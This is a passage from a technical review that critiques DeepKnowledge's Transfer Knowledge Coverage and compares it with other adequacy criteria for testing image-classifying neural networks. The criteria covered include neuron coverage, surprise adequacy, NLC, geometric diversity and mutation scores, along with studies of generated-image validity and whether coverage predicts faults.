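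| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 38.76% → 45.14% | 43.60% → 82.19% | 12.50% → 41.30% | 71.78% → 75.94% |

These results contain no detection rate, so it is unclear what the 10 points in the abstract measure. If they refer to how far the scores rise, most of the comparisons are unfavourable to TKC. k-multisection coverage rises by more than TKC in all 20 combinations of network and attack, and boundary coverage does so in 18. TKC beats neuron coverage on four of the five networks, by as much as 13.72 points on LeNet4, but neuron coverage is the crudest of the older criteria. This part of the experiment omits importance-driven coverage, the criterion most similar to TKC.

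Boundary coverage reacts so strongly partly because it counts activations outside the range seen in training, and attacks evidently produce many of these. TKC instead assigns every activation to the nearest cluster centre. If a neuron's centres are at 0.2 and 1.5, an attacked image that gives it an activation of 9 counts as an ordinary "high" for that neuron.

Some of the published results cannot be right, because adding images can never lower neuron coverage or strong neuron activation coverage. Neuron coverage for ResNet18 falls from 71.78% to 67.21% with BIM images, and strong neuron activation coverage for LeNet5 on SVHN falls from 39.28% to 13.80% with MIM images. As in the settings sweep, the TKC scores are also higher than the definition allows, so they may not measure TKC as Missaoui and colleagues define it.

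### Comparing attacked images with ordinary ones

Adding any new images can raise a coverage score, so the experiment needs a control that adds the same number of ordinary images. Missaoui and colleagues did not run this control, but they report scores for three quarters of each test set and for the whole set. The difference between the two scores is what the last quarter of ordinary images contributed.

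| Network and data | Share of TK neurons | Points added by last quarter of ordinary images | Most points added by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet4, MNIST | 20% | 2.06 | 13.72 |
| LeNet4, MNIST | 30% | 0.99 | 7.31 |
| LeNet5, SVHN | 20% | 1.94 | 1.33 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 0.00 | 8.40 |
| LeNet5, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 2.03 | 0.15 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1.89 | 6.38 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 2.63 | 0.06 |
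| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 1.47 | 0.03 |

On LeNet4, the attacked images add far more to TKC than ordinary ones, so TKC does respond to something particular about them there. On SVHN they add less, and on CIFAR-10 the result reverses when the selection grows from 20% to 30% of the neurons. With ResNet18 and the top 30% of neurons, 3,000 attacked images would appear much less novel than 2,500 ordinary photographs.

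The control is imperfect because each new batch tends to add less than the one before. For ResNet18 with the top 30%, the second, third and fourth quarters added 5.70, 3.82 and 2.63 points. A fifth batch of ordinary images might therefore have added about 2 points, which is still over 30 times what the attacks added.

The reversal is hard to explain. If the top 20% of neurons is part of the top 30%, an image that reaches a new combination of the smaller group also reaches a new combination of the larger one. The same number of new combinations is a smaller percentage for the larger group, which has many more combinations, but this applies equally to ordinary photographs, and their contribution grew from 1.89 to 2.63 points. Without the underlying counts, one can't tell whether the attacked images behave so differently from ordinary ones or the software computed the two scores differently.

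### Why a rise in coverage does not detect an attack

An attack detector has to classify individual images as attacked or ordinary. Its users need to know what share of attacked images it catches and what share of ordinary images it wrongly flags. Liu and colleagues assessed their method for recognising out-of-distribution (OOD) images this way, but Missaoui and colleagues report neither figure. TKC is calculated for a set of images, and an attacked image adds nothing to it if an earlier image has already reached the same combination.

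A tester could use coverage as an alarm for whole batches of images. The tester would draw many batches of 3,000 ordinary images, record how much each raises the coverage score, and flag any new batch that raises it more than nearly all of these did. This might well work with LeNet4, where an attack adds 13 points and ordinary images add about 2. With ResNet18 and the top 30% of neurons, the alarm would not go off. Even a working alarm would not identify the attacked images, and blurred or badly lit photographs might also set it off. It also would not show whether the network had made mistakes, since an attacked image that the network still classifies correctly can raise coverage as much as one that it misclassifies.

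The rise also does not show that the added images test generalisation, because k-multisection and boundary coverage rise too, and neither involves transfer between datasets. As in the settings sweep, Missaoui and colleagues do not compare the TK neurons with randomly chosen ones, so their results do not show that the rise depends on how the neurons were selected.

### Whether generated images are valid tests

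If an altered image no longer shows a recognisable digit, a wrong answer is little evidence of how well the network reads digits. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, measured how often this happens. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, on the same data as the network under test. An autoencoder rebuilds images more accurately when they resemble its training data. They chose the threshold of accuracy that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing, and counted any generated image on the clothing side as invalid.

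Across four MNIST networks and four SVHN networks, an average of 42% of the images from three test generators were invalid, though the share varied widely. Over 90% of DeepXplore's images for the MNIST networks were invalid when it covered part of the digit with a patch, but under 1% were invalid when it added small squares. Another of the generators, DeepConcolic, produced no valid images.

Invalid images can also raise coverage. In one example with LeNet-1, the first 100 valid images from *DeepXplore* covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8%. Another 100 valid images might also have raised coverage, so invalidity may not explain the whole increase. Dola and colleagues report that invalid images covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of their comparisons. That figure includes every comparison for DeepConcolic, which had no valid images to compare.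 Without those, the share is just under 60% (counted from the published tables), and some of the remaining cases are ties at zero. Even so, none of the four criteria they examined reliably separates valid from invalid images. TKC was not among the four, but it has no validity check either.

Dola and colleagues use Fashion MNIST as their example of invalid input for a digit classifier, whereas DeepKnowledge uses it to find the neurons that generalise. The two uses are compatible, because DeepKnowledge never requires the network to classify clothes. A TK neuron that behaves the same way on digits and clothes may have learned a widely useful feature, but it may also be unable to distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones.

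An autoencoder judges validity by resemblance to the training data, which is a poor criterion when the aim is to test generalisation. It may reject a legible digit in an unfamiliar style, which is the kind of input such a test needs. Riccio and Tonella therefore used human judgement, counting an input as valid if a person could confidently give it a label from the task. They had 220 paid assessors judge images from five generators, with two assessors per image, and discarded the images on which the two disagreed. For every image, the network's prediction differed from the label of the starting image, so they also checked whether people still gave the image that original label.

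The table shows some of their results. Sinvad is a generator that alters an image's compressed description inside an autoencoder instead of its pixels.

| Generator and data | Valid by Dola and colleagues' method | Valid by human judgement | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, MNIST | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| *DeepXplore*, MNIST | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Sinvad, MNIST | 97% | 100% | 58% |
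| DLFuzz, SVHN | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad, SVHN | 100% | 90% | 9% |

The autoencoder rejected most of the DLFuzz digits, although people could read all of them. Riccio and Tonella attribute the rejections to backgrounds that are no longer completely black, unlike those in the original MNIST images. The 42% figure therefore probably overstates how many of the images are useless.

Sinvad makes convincing house numbers, but the last column shows that people saw a different digit from the original in 91% of the valid ones, so most of its "failures" on SVHN are not mistakes. Half of those from DLFuzz have the same defect. The study used only the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN, with 100 images per generator, and other digits might keep their labels more or less often.

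Neither study tested FGSM, BIM, MIM or PGD. DLFuzz is the nearest equivalent, since it also adds faint noise to an existing image, and its MNIST results suggest that lightly attacked digits remain legible. Legibility depends largely on how much each pixel may change. With a limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a black background can become only very dark grey. With a limit of 0.5, black and white can both become the same mid-grey, and the digit can vanish.

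Newer generators aim for failures that look natural. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) steer images towards the boundary between two chosen classes instead of perturbing them at random. But people may not know the right answer for images near such a boundary either. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), human assessors accepted only 11 of 25 generated MNIST images (44%) as valid examples of their class when the generator was unrestricted, and 80% at the best setting of a parameter that restricts it.

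In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. They adjust this process until the network under test gives a chosen wrong answer. Their assessors rated the results as up to 90% more realistic than those of two earlier generators, one of them the boundary method of 2025. The developers were evaluating their own tool, but they did measure whether people thought the pictures still fit their labels, as any study of generated tests should.

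### Synthetic and natural shifts

Even a perfectly legible attacked image may poorly represent the new data that a network will meet. Riccio and Tonella point out that such pixel changes rarely occur outside an attack, unless the camera malfunctions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) studied whether resistance to these changes nevertheless predicts performance on natural data, using 204 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

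They first had to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. In their example, one network drops from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on shifted images, and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but the first loses much less. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of network f on the standard and the shifted images, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy one would expect of an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. If ordinary networks with 80% on the standard set usually reach 70% on the shifted one, the first network has an effective robustness of 5 points.

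The main natural shift in the study is ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs from an earlier project to reproduce the original test set. Among networks with special training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to PGD attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05, close to zero. The correlation for robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog was 0.24. A network that resists attacks unusually well is therefore no more likely than others to do unusually well on new photographs of this kind.

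The result differs for other shifts. Networks trained to resist attacks were more consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, since neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as an image and its attacked copy do. But the training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and on the first collection standard networks still classified more of the shifted frames correctly. On a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one network trained against PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without that training. Testers can therefore learn something about generalisation from attacks, but they have to know which natural shift matters before relying on them.

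The weak correlation for corruptions may be partly due to a poor choice of corruptions. Taori and colleagues averaged across 38 types, and found that some, such as changes in brightness, predict natural robustness better than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) follows this up with a method for selecting sets of corruptions, and reports that these sets predict natural robustness better than existing corruption benchmarks do. However, testing the selection still requires natural data.

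For networks without special training, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. DeepKnowledge's TKC would therefore be useful as a measure of how well a test set probes generalisation only if engineers could learn something from it about natural shift that ordinary accuracy doesn't already show. Missaoui and colleagues' experiment with attacks does not address whether they can.

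### Where adversarial testing is the better tool

Adversarial testing remains just as useful for networks that people want to deceive, because attacks are part of the networks' normal use. A spammer or forger has no reason to use only images that a camera would produce. Taori and colleagues, whose results count most strongly against using attacks as a proxy for natural shift, also call adversarial examples a genuine security problem and warn against treating their findings as a reason to stop studying these examples.

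An attack also gives the engineer a failing image to inspect. The engineer can check that its label is still right, then run it through a repaired network to see whether the fault has gone. If TKC is 37%, the remaining 63% consists of combinations of activations, which the engineer can't inspect in this way, and some may be impossible to produce with any image.

High coverage offers little protection against an attacker, who needs only one image that fools the network. Suppose a small change to a picture of a 7 makes the network classify it as a 1 but leaves each selected neuron's activation nearest to the same cluster centre. The original picture has already covered that combination of clusters, so adding the altered one would not raise TKC. An adversarial attack searches for small changes that alter the network's answer, including ones like this that add no coverage.

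## Whether coverage scores predict how many faults a test set finds

Engineers want an adequacy score mainly because they expect higher-scoring test sets to reveal more faults. Missaoui and colleagues report a "substantial correlation" between Transfer Knowledge Coverage (TKC) and a test set's capacity to reveal defects, but they infer this capacity from the rise in coverage when they add attacked images. They also conclude that TKC correlates positively with older criteria, based on a comparison using growing shares of each test set. They do not count the faults that a test set finds in either experiment.

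### Scores that grow with the number of images

The table sets the TKC scores already given for LeNet4 on MNIST, with the top 20% of transfer knowledge (TK) neurons, beside those of the older criteria:

| Criterion | 2,500 images | 5,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TKC | 25.75% | 31.23% | 35.33% | 37.39% |
| k-multisection coverage | 48.9% | 56.26% | 60.26% | 62.71% |
| Boundary coverage | 4.76% | 11.90% | 14.28% | 15.47% |
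| Neuron coverage | 23.80% | 23.80% | 23.80% | 23.80% |
| Importance-driven coverage, 4 neurons | 12.50% | 12.50% | 12.50% | 12.50% |

Missaoui and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and one would mean little because none of these scores can fall when a tester adds images. TKC, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage rise at every step, so any two of them have a Spearman correlation of 1, whatever they measure. TKC also has a correlation of 1 with the total size of the image files, and would have the same correlation with the number of misclassified images as long as every new quarter of the test set contains at least one mistake.

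The unchanging scores do reveal a weakness of neuron coverage. A score of 23.80% fits 10 activated units out of 42 (calculated from the published percentage), and the first 2,500 digits already activate all ten, so the score can't help an engineer decide whether to add the other 7,500. But a criterion whose score keeps rising is not necessarily a better guide to faults, because the score may only reflect the number of images. Separating the effect of coverage from that of size requires comparing test sets with the same number of images.

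### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada and colleagues did this with 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They used four networks that classify digits, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two that steer a car. For each test set, they altered the images with either PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that makes the network give a wrong answer. They also added a term to the attack's objective that penalises uneven activations within a layer. This term raises the activations of inactive neurons, so the attack increases neuron coverage while it searches for mistakes. They measured defect detection as the share of altered images that the network got wrong.

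They then calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and this share for each network and attack at four activation thresholds, giving 64 correlations. Only two were strong and positive, at 0.76 and 0.75, and both came from one digit classifier under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Thirty-three were negative. Changing the threshold alone could reverse the sign. For that classifier and attack, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at 0.2.

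This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets that were not built to raise coverage. The added term competes with the attack's original aim, and the attack succeeded less often as the term's weight increased. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 53% at the lowest weight and 35% at the highest. Some of the negative correlations may therefore come from the attack having two aims at once, rather than from high coverage itself. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim a lack of correlation, not a causal effect, and do not call neuron coverage useless.

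Higher neuron coverage tended to go with less natural images, as judged by two standard measures of how realistic generated pictures are. Of 64 correlations, 44 pointed that way and only one strongly supported the opposite. Higher coverage also tended to push the network's answers towards a few classes. A test set in which the network classifies most images as an 8 exercises little of its behaviour, even if many neurons are active.

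### Counting faults instead of mistakes

The share of misclassified images is an imperfect measure of fault detection because many mistakes may have the same cause. Suppose a network misreads twelve digits in one set of 100, all of them 4s with a closed top that it reads as 9s. In another set of 100, it makes five mistakes of five different kinds. The second set gives an engineer more to repair, even though it produces fewer mistakes.

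Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore estimate faults by grouping similar mistakes. They proceed as follows:

1. They run the network on its training and test images and collect the ones it misclassifies.
2. They pass each of these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on photographs, and record 512 features. They add the correct class and the class that the network under test gave.
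3. They compress the resulting 514 numbers into fewer dimensions and use a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. They discard images that belong to no group.
4. They count each group as one fault. A test set detects the fault if it contains at least one image from the group.

For a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10, this grouped 2,880 mistakes into 187 faults, or about 15 images per fault. To check whether the mistakes in a group have a common cause, the researchers added 85% of the group's images to the training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%. Across the ten largest groups, the retrained networks classified 66.64% of the held-out images correctly, compared with 27.74% of the images in other groups. With ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 29.8%.

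The groups therefore contain related mistakes, but it is less certain that each group has a single cause. The features include the correct and the wrong class, so many groups probably consist of one kind of confusion, such as cats that the network misclassifies as dogs. Extra training on such images would help with other cats like them even if several separate weaknesses caused the confusion. Comparing the groups with random groups of mistakes from the same pair of classes would test this possibility. The checks also leave out the smaller groups, where 15% of the images would often be only one or two.

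With faults defined this way, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random samples of ordinary images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. Within each size, they calculated the Spearman correlation between a score and the number of faults in the sample. Besides the coverage criteria, they tested geometric diversity, which depends only on the images. If V is a table with one row of VGG-16 features per image, then

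G = det(V · Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with rows and columns exchanged and det is the determinant. G is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so G is 1. Two similar images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) span a thin sliver of area 0.1, so G is 0.01.

The table summarises 20 correlations for each criterion, from five sample sizes and four networks: LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 on MNIST, LeNet-4 on Fashion MNIST and the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10. The averages are calculated from the published coefficients.

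| Score | Average correlation with faults | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Neuron coverage | 0.09 | −0.22 | 0.29 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.06 | −0.30 | 0.32 |

With 60 samples, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.25 in either direction. Most of the coverage results fall within that range, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated. That is slightly too strong for top-k coverage, whose correlation with faults was never negative in these 20 comparisons. Geometric diversity correlates with faults more strongly and much more consistently, but it is still a weak guide to how many faults a test set finds. Even its highest correlation, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation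 in the samples' ranks.

The advantage of geometric diversity may also come partly from how the researchers count faults. They count groups of similar mistakes, and both the grouping and the diversity measure use features from VGG-16. A sample that is spread out in those features is therefore more likely to include mistakes from many groups. To check for a related problem, the researchers tested whether samples that covered more groups of images in general, whether classified correctly or not, also contained more faults. They found no significant positive correlation in eight comparisons, which makes the problem less likely. Repeating the study with another network's features would be a more direct check. The choice of measure does affect the results, since neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the number of mistakes in preliminary experiments that counted mistakes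 instead of groups.

The study's design limits how far its results generalise. Random samples of the same size tend to have similar coverage, so the results don't show how many faults a test set built for unusually high coverage would find. The networks were also rather inaccurate. LeNet-5 got 87.85% on MNIST, compared with 98.10% for the version Missaoui and colleagues used, and a more accurate network's mistakes may have different causes.

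### Measuring how surprising an image is

The criteria in the table mostly treat neurons one at a time. Surprise adequacy instead treats all of a layer's activations as one list of numbers, called an activation trace, and measures how unusual a test image's trace is compared with those of the training images. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) describes two main versions. The distance-based version measures the distance from the test image's trace to the nearest training trace. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the test image's trace, and counts the image as more surprising when they are sparse.

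Either version gives one number per image. To score a whole test set, one divides the range of these numbers into equal buckets and takes the share that contain at least one test image:

surprise coverage(T) = (number of buckets that images in T reach) / (number of buckets)

A good score therefore requires a mixture of familiar, unusual and very unusual images, because a set of only very unusual images would fill only the top buckets.

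In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and the training traces are (1, 1) and (4, 4). Test images with the traces (4, 1) and (1, 4) are both 3 away from each training trace, so surprise coverage puts them in the same bucket and counts them as one behaviour, although they activate opposite neurons. TKC, with a low and a high cluster for each neuron, would count two combinations, but it doesn't measure how far a trace is from the training data.

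The choice of buckets also affects the score. In Missaoui and colleagues' comparison on LeNet4, likelihood-based surprise coverage stayed at 0.2% for all four sizes of test set. They used 1,000 buckets with an upper limit of 2,000, so 0.2% means that 10,000 digits fell into two buckets. They suggest that the images weren't surprising enough, but if the range starts at 0, each bucket is 2 units wide, and digits in the same bucket may differ a good deal. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues set the limits from the surprise values they observed in training, which fits the buckets to the network being tested.

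Improving the buckets may not be enough to make surprise coverage a good guide to faults. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' equal-sized samples, likelihood-based surprise coverage had an average correlation of about 0.1 with the number of faults, and distance-based surprise coverage had an average correlation of almost zero.

### NeuraL Coverage and its critics

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), the criterion that Yuan and colleagues propose in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, measures how widely the activations in a layer spread and how they vary together. It uses no thresholds or buckets. For a layer l with m neurons,

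NLC(l) = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j over the test images, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. Covariance is positive when two neurons tend to rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. If two neurons each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 1, the layer scores (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

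*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is a critical review of NLC. Its main objection is that adding tests can lower the score. For example, if two images give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two more images, with activations of 5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues deal with this by updating the score only when it rises and ignoring images that would lower it. The result then depends on the order of the images. In the same example, if the images with 5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 0 to 25 and then to 62.5, but if they come last, it stays at 100. To measure this effect in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network, and on ImageNet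 the gap was 7.46% to 10.42%.

NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when to stop. Although it is meant to combine information from every layer, Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every network they examined. Differences in scale between layers can cause such an imbalance, because covariance grows with the square of the activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by 10 makes its contribution 100 times as large. The harmless rescaling that can change which neurons DeepKnowledge selects therefore affects NLC too.

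Kim and colleagues also object to how NLC combines covariances. They compare two layers of three neurons in which every neuron has a variance of 4. In one layer, the covariance is 1 between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 2 and 3. In the other, it is 2 between neurons 1 and 3. All other covariances are 0. NLC gives both layers the same score because the absolute values have the same sum. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant of the table of covariances instead, which is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They concede that this is slower to compute and leaves the other problems unsolved. The determinant is also always 0 when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test images, so it cannot be used with small test sets on large layers.

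Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence for a criterion. Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets by presumed quality and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking. For example, they assumed that 10,000 original test images should score higher than 1,000 images with adversarial changes that don't alter the network's answers. Only NLC ranked the two sets in that order. Kim and colleagues reply that the altered images may be useful tests because they lie closer to the boundaries between classes.

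To support this, they made 101 mutants (versions with deliberately introduced faults) of a CIFAR-10 network. The original test images exposed 44 of them, and images altered without changing the network's answers exposed 46. This casts doubt on the assumption that the altered images must be worse, though a difference of two mutants doesn't establish that they are better. The reviewers also point out that coverage and fault detection are different properties. A few images chosen because the network fails on them would find many faults and cover little.

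Jinhan Kim earlier helped develop surprise adequacy, a rival criterion, so the review is not entirely disinterested. However, anyone can check the objections about order and added tests with a few lines of arithmetic. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may still be useful for comparing test sets or guiding a test generator, apart from the problem that its score can fall.

Geometric diversity also fails the requirement that added tests never lower the score, because adding a near-duplicate image can reduce the volume it measures almost to zero. Yet in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments, it was the best guide to faults for comparing samples of equal size. The requirement is necessary for tracking the progress of testing, but not for choosing between two sets of 500 images.

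### Predicting the share of faults for one network

An engineer can't tell from a coverage score of 60% what share of the network's faults the tests would find. TEASMA, a method by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, tries to predict that share from the score. It uses Aghababaeyan and colleagues' method to group the network's mistakes on its training images, which already have labels, into faults. A test set's fault detection rate is the share of these faults that it contains at least one example of. TEASMA draws subsets of the training data, 300 at each size, calculates the detection rate and an adequacy score such as coverage for each subset, and fits a curve that predicts the rate from the score. An engineer can then calculate the score of a new test set and read off a predicted rate, with a range of uncertainty, before paying anyone to label the images.

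Each network needs its own curve relating coverage score to the share of faults found. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that the curve was often far from straight and that its shape differed widely between networks. A score of 0.8 might correspond to finding 90% of the faults in one network and 50% in another. This is a further reason not to compare raw coverage percentages across networks.

TEASMA works with any adequacy score. The researchers tried it with distance-based and likelihood-based surprise coverage, input distribution coverage and the mutation score. Input distribution coverage, a later criterion by Dola and colleagues, does not use the network under test. It uses an autoencoder to describe each image by a few numbers, divides the range of each number into parts, and measures how well the tests cover combinations of these parts.

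The mutation score comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers make small changes to a program and count how many of the altered versions, called mutants, the tests can tell from the original. Mutants of a neural network can be made quickly by changing the trained weights, for example by adding noise to them or cutting off a neuron's output. Altering the training data or training program and then retraining is more realistic but slower. In one comparison using LeNet-5 on MNIST, this took over 123 hours, while altering the trained network took less than 49 minutes.

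Researchers have several formulas for the mutation score, and they can give very different results. Suppose the original network correctly classifies four test images, of the digits 3, 5, 3 and 7. One mutant gets the first two wrong and another gets all four wrong. The simplest formula counts the mutants that fail on at least one test, which gives 2/2, or 100%. Another counts the classes on which each mutant fails. The first mutant fails on two of the ten classes and the second on three, so the score is 5/20, or 25%. A third formula averages the share of mutants that misclassify each image, which gives 75%. TEASMA keeps whichever formula predicts faults best.

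The first two formulas count only images that the original network classifies correctly. A tester needs labels to identify those images, which conflicts with the aim of scoring a test set before anyone labels it. The third formula needs no labels, because it only compares each mutant's answer with the original network's answer.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tested TEASMA on eight combinations of network and image dataset, including ImageNet. They compared the predicted and actual fault detection rates of many test subsets. R² is the share of variation in the results that a straight line explains, and the typical error is the root mean square error.

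| Score used for the prediction | Lowest R² | Typical error in the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 9 points |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.90 | 17 points |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 18 points |

Likelihood-based surprise coverage did not accurately predict how many faults a test set finds. The typical error matters more to an engineer than R², because R² stays high even if every prediction is 15 percentage points too optimistic. With a typical error of 17 points, a test set predicted to find 70% of the faults might well find 53% or 87%.

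These results seem to contradict those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between distance-based surprise coverage and the same kind of fault. The size of the test sets probably explains most of the difference. Aghababaeyan and colleagues kept it constant within each comparison, while TEASMA varies it until the subsets range from finding almost no faults to almost all of them. If a fault affects 20 images in every 10,000, a random set of 100 images has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 1,000 has an 86% chance. Larger sets also fill more buckets and expose more mutants. The score and the detection rate would therefore be strongly related even if the score added no information beyond the number of images.

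The result for input distribution coverage supports the same conclusion. This measure gives a test set the same score for every network trained on the same images, yet it predicted the number of faults almost as accurately as distance-based surprise coverage, which depends on the network's activations. The mutation score predicts faults clearly better than both, so it must contain information they lack. The researchers did not include the number of test images among the four scores they compared. Including it would show how much each score improves on simply counting the tests.

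TEASMA also assumes that the training and test images come from similar distributions. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues leave severe shifts out of their experiments because, they argue, a network that does poorly on new data needs retraining anyway. This is reasonable for their purpose, but the assumption excludes the case DeepKnowledge is meant for, where the distributions differ. A network can have faults that no training image reveals, and a high predicted detection rate does not mean that the test set will find them.

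### Which objections apply to TKC

None of these studies tested TKC, so which of their findings apply to it is a matter of judgement. TKC's definition meets the conditions that NLC fails, since adding images can't lower the score, their order doesn't matter and the score can't exceed 100%. TKC is less useful as a signal to stop testing, because 100% may be impossible to reach. Like NLC, it is also sensitive to the scale of a layer.

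DeepKnowledge's choice of neurons might avoid the equal weighting that weakens neuron coverage. If TK neurons enable the network to generalise to new data, unusual combinations of their activations could be more likely to accompany mistakes. It is therefore plausible that DeepKnowledge's scores are more closely linked to faults than neuron coverage is, but confirming this requires counting the faults that test sets find.

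TKC might also be a somewhat safer target for a test generator. Once an image has put a neuron in its highest cluster, pushing the activation further does not raise the score, so maximising TKC favours extreme activations less. A generator could still raise the score by reaching combinations that no natural image produces, and might generate strange pictures to do so.

Kim and colleagues recommend growing test sets only to measure how sensitively a criterion responds as a test set gets stronger. By that standard, TKC did better than neuron coverage in Missaoui and colleagues' comparison. But Kim and colleagues mainly advise comparing criteria by how they respond to test sets that differ in the faults they find, whether the faults are real or artificial.

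The table compares what each criterion requires and the evidence linking it to faults. "Activations" means access to the network's internal values. Only TKC needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset, and only the mutation score may need labels for the test images. The correlations are averages for test sets of equal size, and the errors come from TEASMA's predictions for sets of varying size.

| Criterion | Needs besides the test images | What it scores | Evidence on faults |
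|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Activations | Neurons above a threshold | Correlation 0.09; 2 of 64 strong and positive when an attack raises coverage |
| k-multisection coverage | Activations, training data | Sections of each neuron's range | Correlation 0.12 |
| Surprise coverage, distance | Activations, training data | Range of distances from training traces | Correlation near 0; error 17 points |
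| Surprise coverage, likelihood | Activations, training data | Range of rarity among training traces | Correlation about 0.1; poor predictions |
| NLC | Activations | Spread and joint variation in each layer | Disputed rankings of test sets |
| Input distribution coverage | Training data, an autoencoder | Combinations of image features | Error 18 points |
| Geometric diversity | A separate image network | Volume that the images' features span | Correlation 0.31 |
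| Mutation score | The network's weights, training data, sometimes labels | Altered networks that the tests expose | Error 9 points |
| TKC | Activations, training data, an OOD dataset | Cluster combinations of TK neurons | No fault counts |

Researchers could fill in the last row with existing tools. They could draw several hundred test sets of 500 images each, group the network's mistakes into faults, and correlate each set's TKC with the number of faults it finds. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers would show whether selecting TK neurons adds anything, and geometric diversity would serve as a baseline. As in the pruning experiment, the test sets should include labelled images from a shifted source that was not used to select the neurons. Engineers would have a reason to obtain the second dataset that TKC requires if sets with higher TKC found more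 faults among the shifted images than sets of the same size with lower TKC, and random neurons did not produce the same result.

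## Use on object detectors and language models

Missaoui and colleagues tested DeepKnowledge on small image classifiers, which give one answer per image. An object detector can find any number of objects in a picture, and a language model processes text piece by piece with far more neurons than a digit classifier. Two of DeepKnowledge's developers have since helped apply it to a detector on rescue drones. For language models, the evidence comes from studies of other coverage criteria.

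### A person detector on rescue drones

The EU project SESAME developed methods for making teams of robots safe and secure. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Partner Project* how they used these methods on three drones that search a disaster area for people. The drones use tiny YOLOv4, a compact detector that draws a box around each person it finds. DeepKnowledge assesses this detector in two phases.

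Before deployment, DeepKnowledge calculates a coverage score for a set of test images, as it does for a classifier. During operation, it examines the activation traces of the camera images and estimates how uncertain the detector's output is. This second phase needs data from the first, according to the README of *DeepKnowledge @Designtime & @Runtime version*.

Nikolaou and colleagues do not give the formula they used for the uncertainty estimate. It can't simply be a frame's Transfer Knowledge Coverage (TKC), because every frame reaches exactly one cluster combination, so all frames would get the same score. DeepKnowledge could instead measure how far a frame's activations lie from the cluster centres, or check whether any test image had reached the same combination.

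Detectors also make it harder to select neurons. The published algorithm records the most active neuron for each image, but a person seen from a drone may fill only a small part of the picture, so that neuron may respond to a roof or a road instead. Running the selection on cut-out pictures of people would avoid this, but it would leave out the background, which the detector must learn to ignore. Nikolaou and colleagues don't explain how they handled this, and they don't name the out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset.

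### Comparing images instead of neurons

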